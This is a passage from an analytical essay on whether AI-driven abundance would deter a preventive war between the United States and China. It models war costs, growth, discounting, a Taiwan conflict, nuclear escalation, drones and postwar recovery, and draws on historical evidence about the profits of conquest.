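*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a model about racing rather than war, in which two states can race to superintelligence or agree to pause. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, which supports Drexler's argument if diminishing returns do reduce the value of winning. But when both states are confident that superintelligence is possible and worry little about catastrophe, the state that is behind becomes desperate. In the model, moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more attractive.

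### Status, power and security

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, cannot become plentiful. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about a world of almost unlimited technology, gives the example of first place in a contest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that competition will move towards positional goods, because once AI has met many needs cheaply, people will look for status more than for usefulness. No amount of growth would satisfy a leader who cared only about the state's rank or its share of world power.

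Drexler replies that abundance would make inequality easier to bear. In the 2018 talk, he imagines future billionaires staying on top and building starships, while the poor have "only" orbital spacecraft. In the 2024 essay, he claims only that greater wealth can reduce the problem of status to some degree. This may be a good answer for citizens comparing their living standards, but it is weaker for governments, which compete for rank partly because rank brings influence over others. Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

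Bostrom and colleagues suggest that power has diminishing returns too. They write that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people and a 90% chance of none. If leaders felt the same about their countries, they would value independence far more than control over a rival. That would discourage wars of conquest, but it would also give them a strong reason to act against a rival that seemed likely to end their independence. National leaders may, however, want power more than most people do, since they have spent their careers seeking it.

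Material scarcity might not disappear either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an economic model of automation, finds that falling production costs are not enough for abundance. Some resource or capacity must also stop being scarce relative to demand, which changes as people get richer. Even when consumption is high, access to whatever stays scarce can be concentrated among those who own it or can afford it. States could be rich and still compete over energy, land or the means of making chips.

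The security objection would remain even if every material want were satisfied. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows, citing Drexler's essay, that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict (though it also cites a paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal arguing that AI cannot end scarcity). But it warns that AI could also make countries grow at very different rates and so shift power between them, which rich states can fear as much as poor ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the first country to claim the resources of space could come to dominate all others without fighting them or making them poorer.

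Drexler accepts much of this. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". Drexler's solution is defensive stability, in which each state can protect itself even against a much richer one. The 2024 essay asserts that this is possible but does not show it, and leaves the subject for further investigation.

*Coercive Cooperation* makes a fuller case, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states threaten each other less when defence has the advantage over attack and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects advanced AI to help with both by designing defensive systems, producing them in very large numbers and allowing each side to verify what the other has built. He bases this argument on the general abilities of advanced AI, which he thinks could "thwart anything"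 if properly positioned. He does not describe a particular defence that would hold against an attacker with, say, ten times the resources.

These defences would probably also come too late to remove the motive for preventive war. The AI that could build them is the same technology that might cause the power shift, so one state would probably pull ahead before they were ready.

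## What a war over AI would destroy

A war between the United States and China could kill people and wreck cities, factories and power grids. It could also delay the growth that people expect from AI, or permanently prevent some of it. If the expected growth is large, even a war that does terrible damage today may destroy only a small share of expected future wealth. A war that leaves most cities standing may still destroy much of that wealth by delaying or preventing growth.

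### Present assets, delay and permanent loss

The earlier calculations applied a single share destroyed (d) to today's wealth and to all later wealth. A closer estimate has to separate them. Let d now be the fraction of today's assets that war destroys, and let g be the share of growth lost, meaning the expected fraction of future growth that the war forfeits for good. If later wealth is V times today's, one part of it matches what already exists and the other V−1 parts are growth. The war then costs this share of the total:

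[d + g(V−1)] / V.

If g equals d, the result is d for any V, as in the earlier calculations. If g is zero, the result is d/V, which approaches zero as expected growth rises. The table compares two hypothetical wars.

| Growth multiple (V) | War destroys 50% of today's assets and 1% of growth | War destroys 5% of today's assets and 30% of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 17.5% |
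| 10 | 5.9% | 27.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 30.0% |

The war that ruins half of today's assets causes the larger loss only while V is below about 2.6. With thousandfold growth, today's assets make up 0.1% of the total, so destroying all of them would reduce that total by no more than 0.1%, provided the survivors could still achieve the growth. A decision-maker who weighed only total wealth would give present assets almost no weight.

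Real leaders may not reason this way, because they answer to people alive now, who would blame them for losing a city whatever the economy might look like in fifty years. Diminishing returns to wealth also make present assets matter more. A leader who valued the rich future only twice as much as the present would use the row for V = 2, where losing half of today's assets removes about a quarter of the total.

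Deaths also differ from damaged buildings because people who die in the war lose their whole share of later growth, even if the survivors' economy grows as much as it would have without the war. Suppose a leader cares only about the present population, and everyone in it would have shared equally in the growth. A war that killed 10% of that population would then make g at least 10%, however fast the economy recovered.

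### How large a loss would deter an attack

In Powell's model, a patient, risk-neutral state gains from war only if the power shift (Δ) exceeds d/(1−d). With growth included, the combined share lost takes the place of d. Rearranged, the condition is that war must cost less than

Δ / (1+Δ)

of everything at stake. For a shift of 10 percentage points the limit is about 9%, and for a shift of 30 points it is about 23%.

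Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war today but expects its rival to dominate it completely if it waits, so that Δ is 0.5. Fighting gives the state half of whatever the war leaves. Waiting gives it at most what the rival saves by not fighting, since the rival could take everything else by force. If war destroys a third of the total, both choices are worth a third, and the state gains nothing by attacking. Even a shift from parity to complete domination would therefore not justify a war that destroys more than a third of the total. If nuclear deterrence prevented such domination, the shift and the limit would both be smaller. The limit is higher for a state that starts out ahead, because it can lose more by waiting, but it never exceeds one half.

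With V at 1,000, this is almost entirely a limit on g. The state in the example would gain from a war that destroyed all of its present assets, as long as the war forfeited less than about 33% of growth.

The limit of one third relies on the earlier, generous assumption that the rival would pass on everything it saved by avoiding a war. It also assumes that a later war would do as much damage as a war today, which is doubtful if the rival had become overwhelmingly strong. If the rival could win a later war that destroyed only 5% of the total, the declining state would get at most 5% by waiting. The declining state would then gain from fighting now unless the war destroyed more than 90%.

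### Delay compared with permanent loss

Most wartime damage delays growth without ending it, and philosophers and politicians are likely to disagree about how much a delay matters. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on conservative assumptions. He still concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By this reasoning, a war that held back AI for twenty years would do almost no harm if humanity still reached the same future.

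Bostrom's argument gives future lives the same weight as present ones. He writes that some discounting would not change the conclusion. However, a rate of even a few percent a year does change it. At 3%, permanently losing 1% of the benefits is only as bad as delaying them all by about four months, if they come as a steady flow once they begin. The next table shows how much of the value of growth a leader would consider lost through delay alone.

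| Yearly discount rate | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay | Delay that costs a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 406 years |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 41 years |
| 3% | 13.7% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 14 years |
| 10% | 37.9% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 4 years |

For a leader who discounts the future, delaying growth has the same effect as increasing g. The war that destroyed half of today's assets and 1% of growth reduced a thousandfold total by only about 1%. If it also delayed growth by ten years, the loss would be about 26% at a discount rate of 3%. The limit of Δ/(1+Δ) still applies to such a leader, because anything the rival could pay today would be trivial compared with thousandfold growth.

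Delay also leads to more deaths if AI would have prevented them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, and notes that about 170,000 of them die every day. That is about 62 million a year, so if superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, a ten-year delay might result in more deaths than any past war. The number would be lower than this calculation implies, since even excellent treatments take time to develop and distribute.

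In Bostrom's model, discounting the future makes delay more acceptable when the main benefit of superintelligence is a longer life, because most of the extra years are far away. But when life would also be much better, discounting can make delay less acceptable, because improvements such as greater wealth would begin as soon as superintelligence arrived.

A leader who looked only four or five years ahead, however, might expect little of the growth to arrive in that time. V would then be close to 1 for that leader, and damage to present assets would again be the main loss from war.

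A war could also slow growth for a long time afterwards. *The Economics of War*, a 2026 growth model, finds that some military spending can raise growth by encouraging innovation, but too much crowds out civilian investment. Political pressure can keep military spending above the best level, in what the paper calls a "permanent war economy". An economy that grew by 2.5% a year instead of 3% would be about 39% smaller after a century, and would need about twenty more years to reach the size it would otherwise have had. This loss is therefore also a delay, unless the slow growth never ends.

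### A war over Taiwan

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies Taiwan as a likely flashpoint, because it makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips and China disputes its status. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. American output would fall by 6.6% and Chinese output by 11%. The analysts assume a 40% loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

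These losses are enormous for one year but small compared with the value of all future output. At a discount rate of 3%, one year makes up about 3% of the value of an endless, steady stream of output. If everything recovered after a year, the war would cost the United States about 0.2% of that value and China about 0.3%, even without growth from AI. A patient state that counted only these losses might fight over a power shift of less than one percentage point.

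The estimate is too low for a preventive war over AI. Bloomberg Economics assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific region, neither country strikes the other's homeland and nobody uses nuclear weapons. An attack on a rival's AI programme would probably break at least the second assumption, because most of the rival's data centres are on its own territory. The American figure also leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and magnets, and the analysts warn that a collapse of the AI investment boom could add to the damage.

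The loss of chips would matter more for growth. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which perform the calculations in AI data centres. Bloomberg Economics thinks fighting might unavoidably damage the plants, because many military targets are close to them. It also thinks cyberattacks or cut cables could stop production in plants that survived. If a blockade left plants idle but intact, their exports could take months to restart. Destroyed plants would take much longer to replace. Even the expansion already under way in the United States and Europe is gradual. The analysts expect it to reduce the number of German cars that depend on Taiwanese chips from 1.9 million in 2026 to about 1 million in 2030.

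Suppose replacement took five years and AI brought no growth in the meantime. This assumption is pessimistic, because existing chips would keep working and other countries would still make some new ones. At a discount rate of 3%, the delay would reduce the value of growth by about 14%. That loss would outweigh a power shift of up to 16 percentage points, but not a slide from parity to domination.

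The shortage might not hurt the two countries equally. Bloomberg Economics expects a 30% shortfall in chips for Chinese manufacturers, because China would keep its own output at home, while production of advanced electronics elsewhere would fall by 75%. China's economy would still lose more overall. But if the shortage slowed American AI more than Chinese AI, Chinese leaders who feared falling behind might be less deterred than one would expect from the global total.

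### Nuclear war and long-run recovery

The possible losses are far larger if the war becomes nuclear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

Scientists disagree widely about how much damage a nuclear war would do. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most would die of famine after smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so neither result applies directly to a war between China and the United States.

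Economic estimates are weaker still. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) examines scenarios from a single warhead to a 2,000-warhead exchange between major powers, covering the weeks to decades after a war but excluding radioactive fallout. The committee concluded that researchers lack the data and models to link any scenario to a precise social or economic outcome, because uncertainty accumulates at each step from fires to climate to harvests to human behaviour.

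Even a very destructive nuclear war might cause little permanent loss of growth. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a forum overview for people choosing which global problems to work on, puts the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%. It estimates the existential risk from nuclear war (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) at about 0.01%, with a range of 0.005% to 1%. Dividing this risk by the chance of war gives a g of about 0.02% to 0.05% per war, or at most 5% using the highest risk estimate.

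Critics reply that this misses the indirect effects. One response to the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that a war that devastated NATO countries and Russia could contribute to other catastrophes or leave terrible regimes permanently in power. A comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* suggests that the greatest long-term danger is that civilisation would take a worse course after a collapse. Such partial losses belong in g. For example, a one-in-four chance that a war makes the whole future a fifth less valuable would add five percentage points to g, even with no risk of extinction.

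Research on recovery from collapse supports a low g for extinction, but hardly constrains g for a worse future. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, examines the risk that survivors would die out within decades, but sets aside permanent stagnation and unrecoverable dystopia. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* argues that a recovered society's values and institutions could be better or worse than today's.

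A recovery could also come too late to matter to a leader. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a collapse could last for generations or centuries and still be recoverable. A century's delay is minor to someone who doesn't discount the future, but discounting at 3% a year reduces the value of the delayed growth by about 95%. A leader who discounted at that rate would see the delay as almost the same as permanent loss.

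Whose future a leader counts matters at least as much. If a nuclear war killed five billion of the world's eight billion people but the survivors eventually achieved all the expected growth, a leader who cared only about total wealth might put g below 1%. One who cared about the people alive today would put it above 60%, because the dead would receive none of the growth.

Even a moderate risk of escalation would deter that leader. If nuclear war destroyed 60% of everything at stake and a conventional war destroyed almost nothing, a 15% chance of escalation would outweigh a power shift of 10 points. The chance would have to be about 55% to outweigh a slide from parity to being dominated.

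### War and control over AI

A war could also forfeit growth by making people more likely to lose control of AI. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI leaves less time for safety research and careful deployment. Wartime governments would have even stronger reasons to hurry. If losing control would forfeit all the growth, a war that raised the chance of losing control by five percentage points would add five points to g.

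An attack might instead reduce the danger by stopping a reckless AI programme, and its contribution to g would then be negative. Leaders who believed a rival was about to lose control of its AI could see an attack as a way to protect the future. They could easily be wrong, because the attack might move the work to hidden sites or persuade other countries to race faster.

### Who would bear the losses

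An attacker's decision depends on the losses its leaders care about, and much of the damage would fall on other countries. In the Taiwan estimate, output falls by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union, compared with 6.6% in the United States. With economies of about $30 trillion and $20 trillion a year, the United States and China would together bear roughly $4 trillion of the $10.6 trillion loss, and other countries would bear the rest. If the attacker's leaders ignored damage to allies and neutral countries, they would be more willing to fight than a calculation of worldwide losses implies.

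Nuclear war would do more harm to the countries that fought it than to others. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional vulnerability to global catastrophes, the worst direct harm would probably be in nuclear-armed states and their allies, and the Southern Hemisphere might fare better. Countries outside the war would still suffer. Even a limited exchange could raise food prices, disrupt power and water systems and cause economic shocks far from any explosion, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*.

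A preventive attack is usually meant to delay a rival's AI, so the attacker would count the lost growth as a loss only to the extent that it expected to share in the benefits. If it expected a tenth of them to reach it through trade and shared discoveries, and the attack destroyed 30% of the rival's growth, the world would lose the full 30% but the attacker would lose the equivalent of only 3% of that growth.

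## How automated forces and fast rebuilding change the cost of war

Estimates of what a war would destroy come largely from past wars, in which people did both the fighting and the rebuilding. With advanced AI, machines could replace soldiers, so a government could fight without losing many of its own troops. Automated factories that build more factories could also replace wartime losses in a few years instead of a few decades. Either change would lower the share destroyed (d), which usually makes preventive war more attractive.

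### From a 30% loss to a 10% loss

The baseline calculation assumes even odds today, a Δ of 0.3 and no growth. If war destroys 30% of everything, fighting now is worth 3.5 of today's pies to the declining state and the best credible peace is worth 4.96, so the two sides can settle. If war destroys only 10%, fighting is worth 4.5 pies and the best credible peace is worth 3.52, so the declining state attacks.

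A lower cost of war increases what the declining state can gain by fighting now. It also reduces what that state can expect from peace, because a rival that can fight at low cost later has less reason to concede anything. These effects can occur separately, because the first depends on the cost of war today and the second on its cost after the technology has improved. The table shows each effect separately, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and values in multiples of today's pie.

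| War now destroys | Later war would destroy | Fighting now, V = 1 | Best credible peace, V = 1 | Fighting now, V = 10 | Best credible peace, V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3.5 | 4.96 | 31.9 | 40.6 |
| 10% | 30% | 4.5 | 4.96 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| 30% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.52 | 31.9 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5 | 3.52 | 41.0 | 26.2 |

If war is still costly today but both sides expect it to cost little later, that expectation could lead the declining state to attack now. Without growth, the state is almost indifferent between attacking and waiting, but it attacks if later wealth is ten times today's.

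### Armies with fewer soldiers

If d simply counts lives, soldiers' deaths are a small part of it. A war that killed 400,000 American troops, about as many as died in the Second World War, would kill roughly 0.12% of today's population. Replacing all of those troops with machines would lower d by about a tenth of a percentage point. The machines would cost money, though often less than crewed equivalents. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) gives a price of just over $4 million for a Predator drone and $17 million for a similarly capable crewed reconnaissance plane.

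If automated forces make leaders much more willing to fight, the reason is probably political. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, with the steepest drop early in each war. Critics of drones argue that leaders who no longer have to write condolence letters will go to war more lightly.

Walsh and Schulzke tested this idea on Americans in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). Participants read a mock news story about a planned American attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. They were randomly assigned to read that the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and then rated their support for the plan on a seven-point scale. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, the odds of giving the plan the fullest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. The difference was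 somewhat larger among 1,202 people recruited online.

Participants expected many more American casualties from a ground attack, but their expectations of success and of civilian deaths hardly varied with the weapon used. This suggests that concern for the troops explains the difference in support. But many participants supported the attack whatever the weapon, and Walsh and Schulzke doubt that such a small effect would decide whether the country went to war.

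Researchers found no clear difference in support between using drones and using crewed aircraft, perhaps because Americans have become used to air campaigns in which few pilots die. China could shoot down far more aircraft than al Qaeda could, so removing the crews might affect support more in a war between great powers.

People who read about a government using drones may also assume that ground troops would be in unusual danger, and so imagine a different war from people who read about ground troops. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which they told participants that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support no longer differed between drones and ground troops. Experiments in the dissertation *Prone to Drone*, however, found that people saw drones as less risky and supported force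 more as a result. Drones' effect on public opinion is probably modest, and it may depend on how leaders explain their choice.

Automated forces may affect leaders' willingness to go to war more than voters'. Walsh and Schulzke cite several researchers who think American policymakers overestimate the public's aversion to casualties. If they are right, replacing soldiers with machines could remove a constraint that leaders had largely imagined. All of this evidence concerns the United States, and Chinese leaders may weigh military deaths differently.

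### Drones and escalation

The risk of escalation adds far more to the expected cost of a war between nuclear powers than soldiers' deaths do, and drones might reduce that risk. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

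Lin-Greenberg examined this difference in seven wargames with 28 players with military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike. The other three teams lost a plane and its crew of four, and all of them proposed one. Two of these teams also planned to send forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies.

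Seven games are too few for statistical tests, but a survey experiment with 158 American officers gave a similar result. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

These results describe how a state responds when it loses a drone, whereas a preventive attack on an AI programme would destroy data centres and perhaps kill the people working in them. The victim's government would have little reason to care whether the attacking aircraft had pilots. Drones might therefore encourage an attacker to launch a limited strike without making the victim any less likely to retaliate.

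Lin-Greenberg reports from a separate wargame that states may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect no retaliation. Repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

### Cheap forces on the other side

The defender would also have access to cheap automated forces. More than 80 countries already operate aerial drones, according to Lin-Greenberg. Large numbers of cheap interceptors could make a data centre or missile base much harder to destroy.

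In the baseline example with d at 10%, the declining state attacks partly because it has a 50% chance of winning. If better defences reduced that chance below about 39% while the rival's later chance stayed at 80%, the two sides could settle again. With tenfold growth, the declining state's chance would have to fall below about 32%.

Retaliation would also become easier to order. A president might be more willing to send drones than pilots deep into a rival's territory, and the targets could include power stations and chip plants. An attacker that expected this would have to include the damage in its estimate of d.

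Civilian losses may not fall when military losses do. If an enemy has few soldiers left to kill, striking its factories and cities may seem the only way to make it suffer for continuing the war. Suppose that 20 percentage points of the 30% loss come from civilian damage and the risk of nuclear war, and 10 from military losses. Even if military losses fell to zero, d would still be 20%. At that level, war becomes certain in the baseline only once later wealth exceeds about 1.67 times today's.

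Public opinion may restrain leaders more when civilians are likely to die. In an earlier experiment by Walsh with 1,248 participants, described in Lawfare, the likelihood of civilian deaths seemed to reduce support for an attack more than American military deaths did. In another experiment, summarised on the blog beSpacific, people who had read about precision weapons were less tolerant of civilian deaths than those who had read about other weapons. A government that promised an automated war with few civilian deaths could lose support quickly if many civilians died.

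### How quickly countries have rebuilt

Suppose a war halves a country's output, which then climbs steadily back to its former level. At a discount rate of 3%, the country loses about 12% of the value of all its future output if the recovery takes 20 years, but less than 4% if it takes five. To justify the war, a patient state would need to expect a power shift of about 14 percentage points with the slower recovery, while a shift of less than 4 points would be enough with the faster one.

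Some countries have rebuilt surprisingly quickly after wars, even without robots. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) studied the power of winners, losers and neutral countries in 32 cases. War had little lasting effect on winners and neutrals, and the losers' setback faded over 15 to 20 years, a recovery Organski and Kugler called the "phoenix factor".

*Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, 2013) examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the countries regained their populations, but only the most developed recovered economically within a generation. Less developed countries recovered partially, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty. The United States and China would probably be more like the countries that recovered.

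Japan provides the most detailed evidence. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings and about two-thirds of the productive capacity in 66 cities. The typical bombed city still regained its former share of Japan's urban population within about 20 years.

Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, tested whether a large enough shock could push a city permanently onto a different path, as some economic theories predict. They studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and found no sign of such a shift. Cities typically regained their earlier share of manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before.

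This evidence compares Japanese cities with one another, so it cannot show how much poorer the war made Japan as a whole. A city could regain its old share of a smaller national economy. The firebombing of Tokyo also left modest local disadvantages that lasted for decades, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

The economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland made a similar comparison for Vietnam, using American military records of bombing in 584 districts. Heavily bombed districts might have differed from others before the war, so they also used each district's distance from the border between North and South to isolate the effect of bombing. They found no evidence that bombing had left districts with more poverty or with lower consumption, literacy or population density by 2002. As in Japan, comparing districts cannot reveal losses that affected the whole country equally.

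### What made recovery possible

Most of the population was still alive when these recoveries began. In the Japanese cities that suffered casualties, deaths averaged about 1% of residents, although the share was far higher in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many people fled, but they could return with their skills. The bombing also left about 80% of Japan's roughly 300 larger cities almost untouched, and these could supply workers and materials.

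The importance of outside aid is less clear. Government spending to rebuild particular Japanese cities accounted for less than one percentage point of postwar growth in the hardest-hit ones, including Tokyo and Hiroshima. That figure excludes most food aid and industrial subsidies, which helped the whole country. Kugler and colleagues conclude that aid was incidental to recovery in the most developed countries, but that less developed ones sometimes needed it.

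Hiroshima's recovery also depended on people's expectations. Yamagishi (2023) finds that the city's totally destroyed centre regained its population density within five years, though it had no special natural or transport advantages. In a calibrated model of the city, this recovery came largely from people's wish to live and work near one another and their belief that the centre would recover. Fewer people might rebuild if they expected another attack.

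Japan and West Germany were also able to rebuild because the fighting had ended and the victors came to support their recovery. The winner of a preventive war over AI would want to prevent recovery, at least in the industries that had worried it. The loser might never regain its position if the winner kept bombing new data centres or blocked chip imports. Otherwise, the loser could rebuild and the power shift could begin again.

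Rebuilding might be easier in some ways than it was in 1945, because an automated economy's skills would be stored partly in software, and a country could keep copies of its best AI models in many places. But those copies would be of little use without enough chips and electricity. Chipmaking also depends on specialised suppliers in several countries. A Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips. If war cut off such suppliers, a country could be unable to replace its chip plants even if it had plenty of skilled workers, human or artificial.

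### Factories that build factories

Forethought estimates that fully automated factories and robots could reproduce themselves about once a year with today's physical technology and AI able to do all the mental work. It expects the pace to increase as the technology improves. By comparison, an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

If automated industry doubles every year, a war that destroyed half of it would set it back by one year, and a war that destroyed 90% would set it back by about 3.3 years. At a discount rate of 3%, these delays would reduce the value of later growth by about 3% and 9%. Even very heavy bombing could then leave d near or below 10%, the level at which the declining state attacks in the baseline.

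An estimate of one doubling a year assumes that every essential input can keep up. Supplies of electricity, copper, steel and other materials would have to double too, but world electricity demand has recently grown by only a few percent a year, and new mines can take years to open. Robots can work through the night, but they would still have to wait for concrete to cure and for the materials to make power transformers. These problems would be worse after a war, because power grids, ports and refineries are likely targets.

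If other construction became faster, recovery would depend more on the slowest remaining step. Suppose automated builders could replace ordinary factories in one year but still needed five years for advanced chip plants. If further AI growth depended on new chips, the five-year delay alone would reduce the value of that growth by about 14%, as in the Taiwan example. So d would be low only if AI also sped up chipmaking or enough chips survived the war.

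Fast rebuilding also makes an attack less useful. A strike that destroyed half of a rival's automated industry would delay the rival by only a year if it could double its industry every year, whereas a single attack on slower-growing industry could cause a delay of a decade. The attacker might therefore have to strike repeatedly, risking retaliation each time.

Yet losing a year could matter a great deal if the attacker's industry was growing at the same speed. If both economies double every year, a country that is a year behind is half the size of its rival and stays half the size. The rebuilt country might soon be richer than before the war but still weaker relative to its rival. Fast growth restored the balance after earlier wars when the losers grew faster than the winners, but it wouldn't do so if both grew at the same rate.

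### What leaders expect war to cost

Leaders decide whether to fight based on the losses they expect, and AI could lower those expectations well before it lowers actual losses. In MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that drones are cheaper "in the minds of decision-makers" because nobody is on board. Similarly, a government might discount damage that it expects robots to repair, even if nobody has built those robots yet.

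Suppose leaders think war would destroy 10% of everything, when it would really destroy 30%. In the baseline example without growth, they would expect fighting to bring almost one pie more than the best credible peace. In fact, they would be giving up a possible settlement worth 4.96 pies for a war worth 3.5.

This mistake is especially likely in a preventive war, because leaders would have to act before their rival's AI had matured. At that stage, large automated industries might not exist anywhere. Rebuilding would depend on unfinished AI, and the war could destroy the chips and laboratories needed to complete it.

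## When wealth invites attack: evidence from conquest and commodity prices

In the calculation so far, the winner of a war gets everything that the war leaves intact. Few real winners have gained that much. Much of a modern country's wealth lies in its people's skills, its credit and its firms' dealings with foreign suppliers, and these may lose their value once foreign troops arrive. An oil field, by contrast, is worth nearly as much to a conqueror as to its owner.

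Let the seizable share (s) be the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner can take and keep, and suppose that the loser keeps the rest. Powell's model has no such term. Adding it changes the later advantage of fighting from Δ(1−d) − d to

s × Δ(1−d) − d.

A low s weakens two motives for war. The declining state gains less by winning now, and it loses less by waiting because its stronger rival can take less from it later. The table shows how large s must be before a patient state gains from war.

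| Share destroyed (d) | s needed if Δ = 0.3 | s needed if Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 11% |
| 10% | 37% | 22% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% |
| 25% | war never pays | 67% |

These figures again assume that the rising state passes on everything it saves by avoiding war. If it keeps those savings, any s above zero leads to war once V is large enough. However, for two states of equal strength and wealth, halving s doubles the V required.

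### Whether conquerors can profit from industrial economies

The English writer Norman Angell argued in 1910 that an industrial country could no longer enrich itself by conquering another, which amounts to setting s near zero. He reasoned that modern wealth depends on credit and commercial contracts. If an invader confiscated property, credit would collapse, and the invader's own economy would suffer because banks and traders in different countries depended on one another. If it respected property, it would gain nothing. Angell pointed out that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German received any Alsatian property.

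Angell also noted that Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82. Small countries could evidently be prosperous and creditworthy without military power, but this doesn't show that an occupier could not profit from them. A government may also care more about the taxes it can collect in a territory than about who owns the land.

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examines whether invaders profit from occupying industrial societies. Its cases include Germany's occupations in both world wars, Japan's empire and the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe. Liberman found that a ruthless invader could repress opposition and force people to collaborate. Richer societies had more to take, and their people depended on wages and supplies that an occupier could cut off. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that an occupied industrial country was worth half as much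 economically as a committed ally. He attributed poor returns, such as Germany's in Belgium during the First World War, to a lack of ruthlessness.

France under German occupation shows how much a victor could extract. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, put France's payments to Germany at about 37% of French output in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. Official output figures miss a large black market, which makes these shares somewhat too high, but the shares also exclude looting and requisitions. Over the whole occupation, France paid the equivalent of 111% of its 1939 output. The indemnity that Germany imposed on France in 1871 was 25% of one year's output.

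Germany obtained most of this without having to seize it by force. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost, and set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for German buyers. The Vichy government had to raise the money through taxes, bonds and newly created francs. Its leaders saw collaboration as a lesser evil than violent seizure, which kept the cost of extraction low for Germany. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2008), the researchers concluded that the payments were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact.

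In 1941 and 1942, then, Germany took about the minimum share that would make war worthwhile in the model, if the war destroys a tenth of everything and the power shift is 30 points. But the model assumes that the winner collects its share forever, whereas Germany collected for four years from an economy that was shrinking under the burden, and the wider war ruined Germany itself.

Control of the country seems to have mattered a great deal. After the First World War the Allies demanded huge reparations from Germany but left it to govern itself. As Occhino and colleagues recount, Germany defaulted, and by then it had borrowed more from abroad than it had repaid.

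### Objections to Liberman's evidence

Liberman deliberately counted only the economic returns from occupation. He left out the cost of the war and any sanctions from other states, and accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay if you include them. His work is therefore evidence about s, and d needs a separate estimate. He also left out the benefit of neutralising a hostile neighbour, which is the main purpose of a preventive war.

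The political scientist Stephen Brooks objects in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and control. A population that resists fiercely is harder to conquer and would probably also be harder to exploit. Nazi Germany occupied France quite easily, but might have had much more trouble in Britain. Liberman's cases could therefore overstate the typical s.

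Brooks also doubts that the Soviet Union profited from Eastern Europe, the study's only case from after 1945. He cites a RAND estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national output in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64% of that cost, or up to nearly 2% of output. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked to learn that subsidies to the East European allies came to $17 billion a year. Liberman had argued that the allies' own military spending was worth more than the subsidies, but Brooks questions whether their armies would have fought loyally for Moscow.

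### Production that a conqueror cannot capture whole

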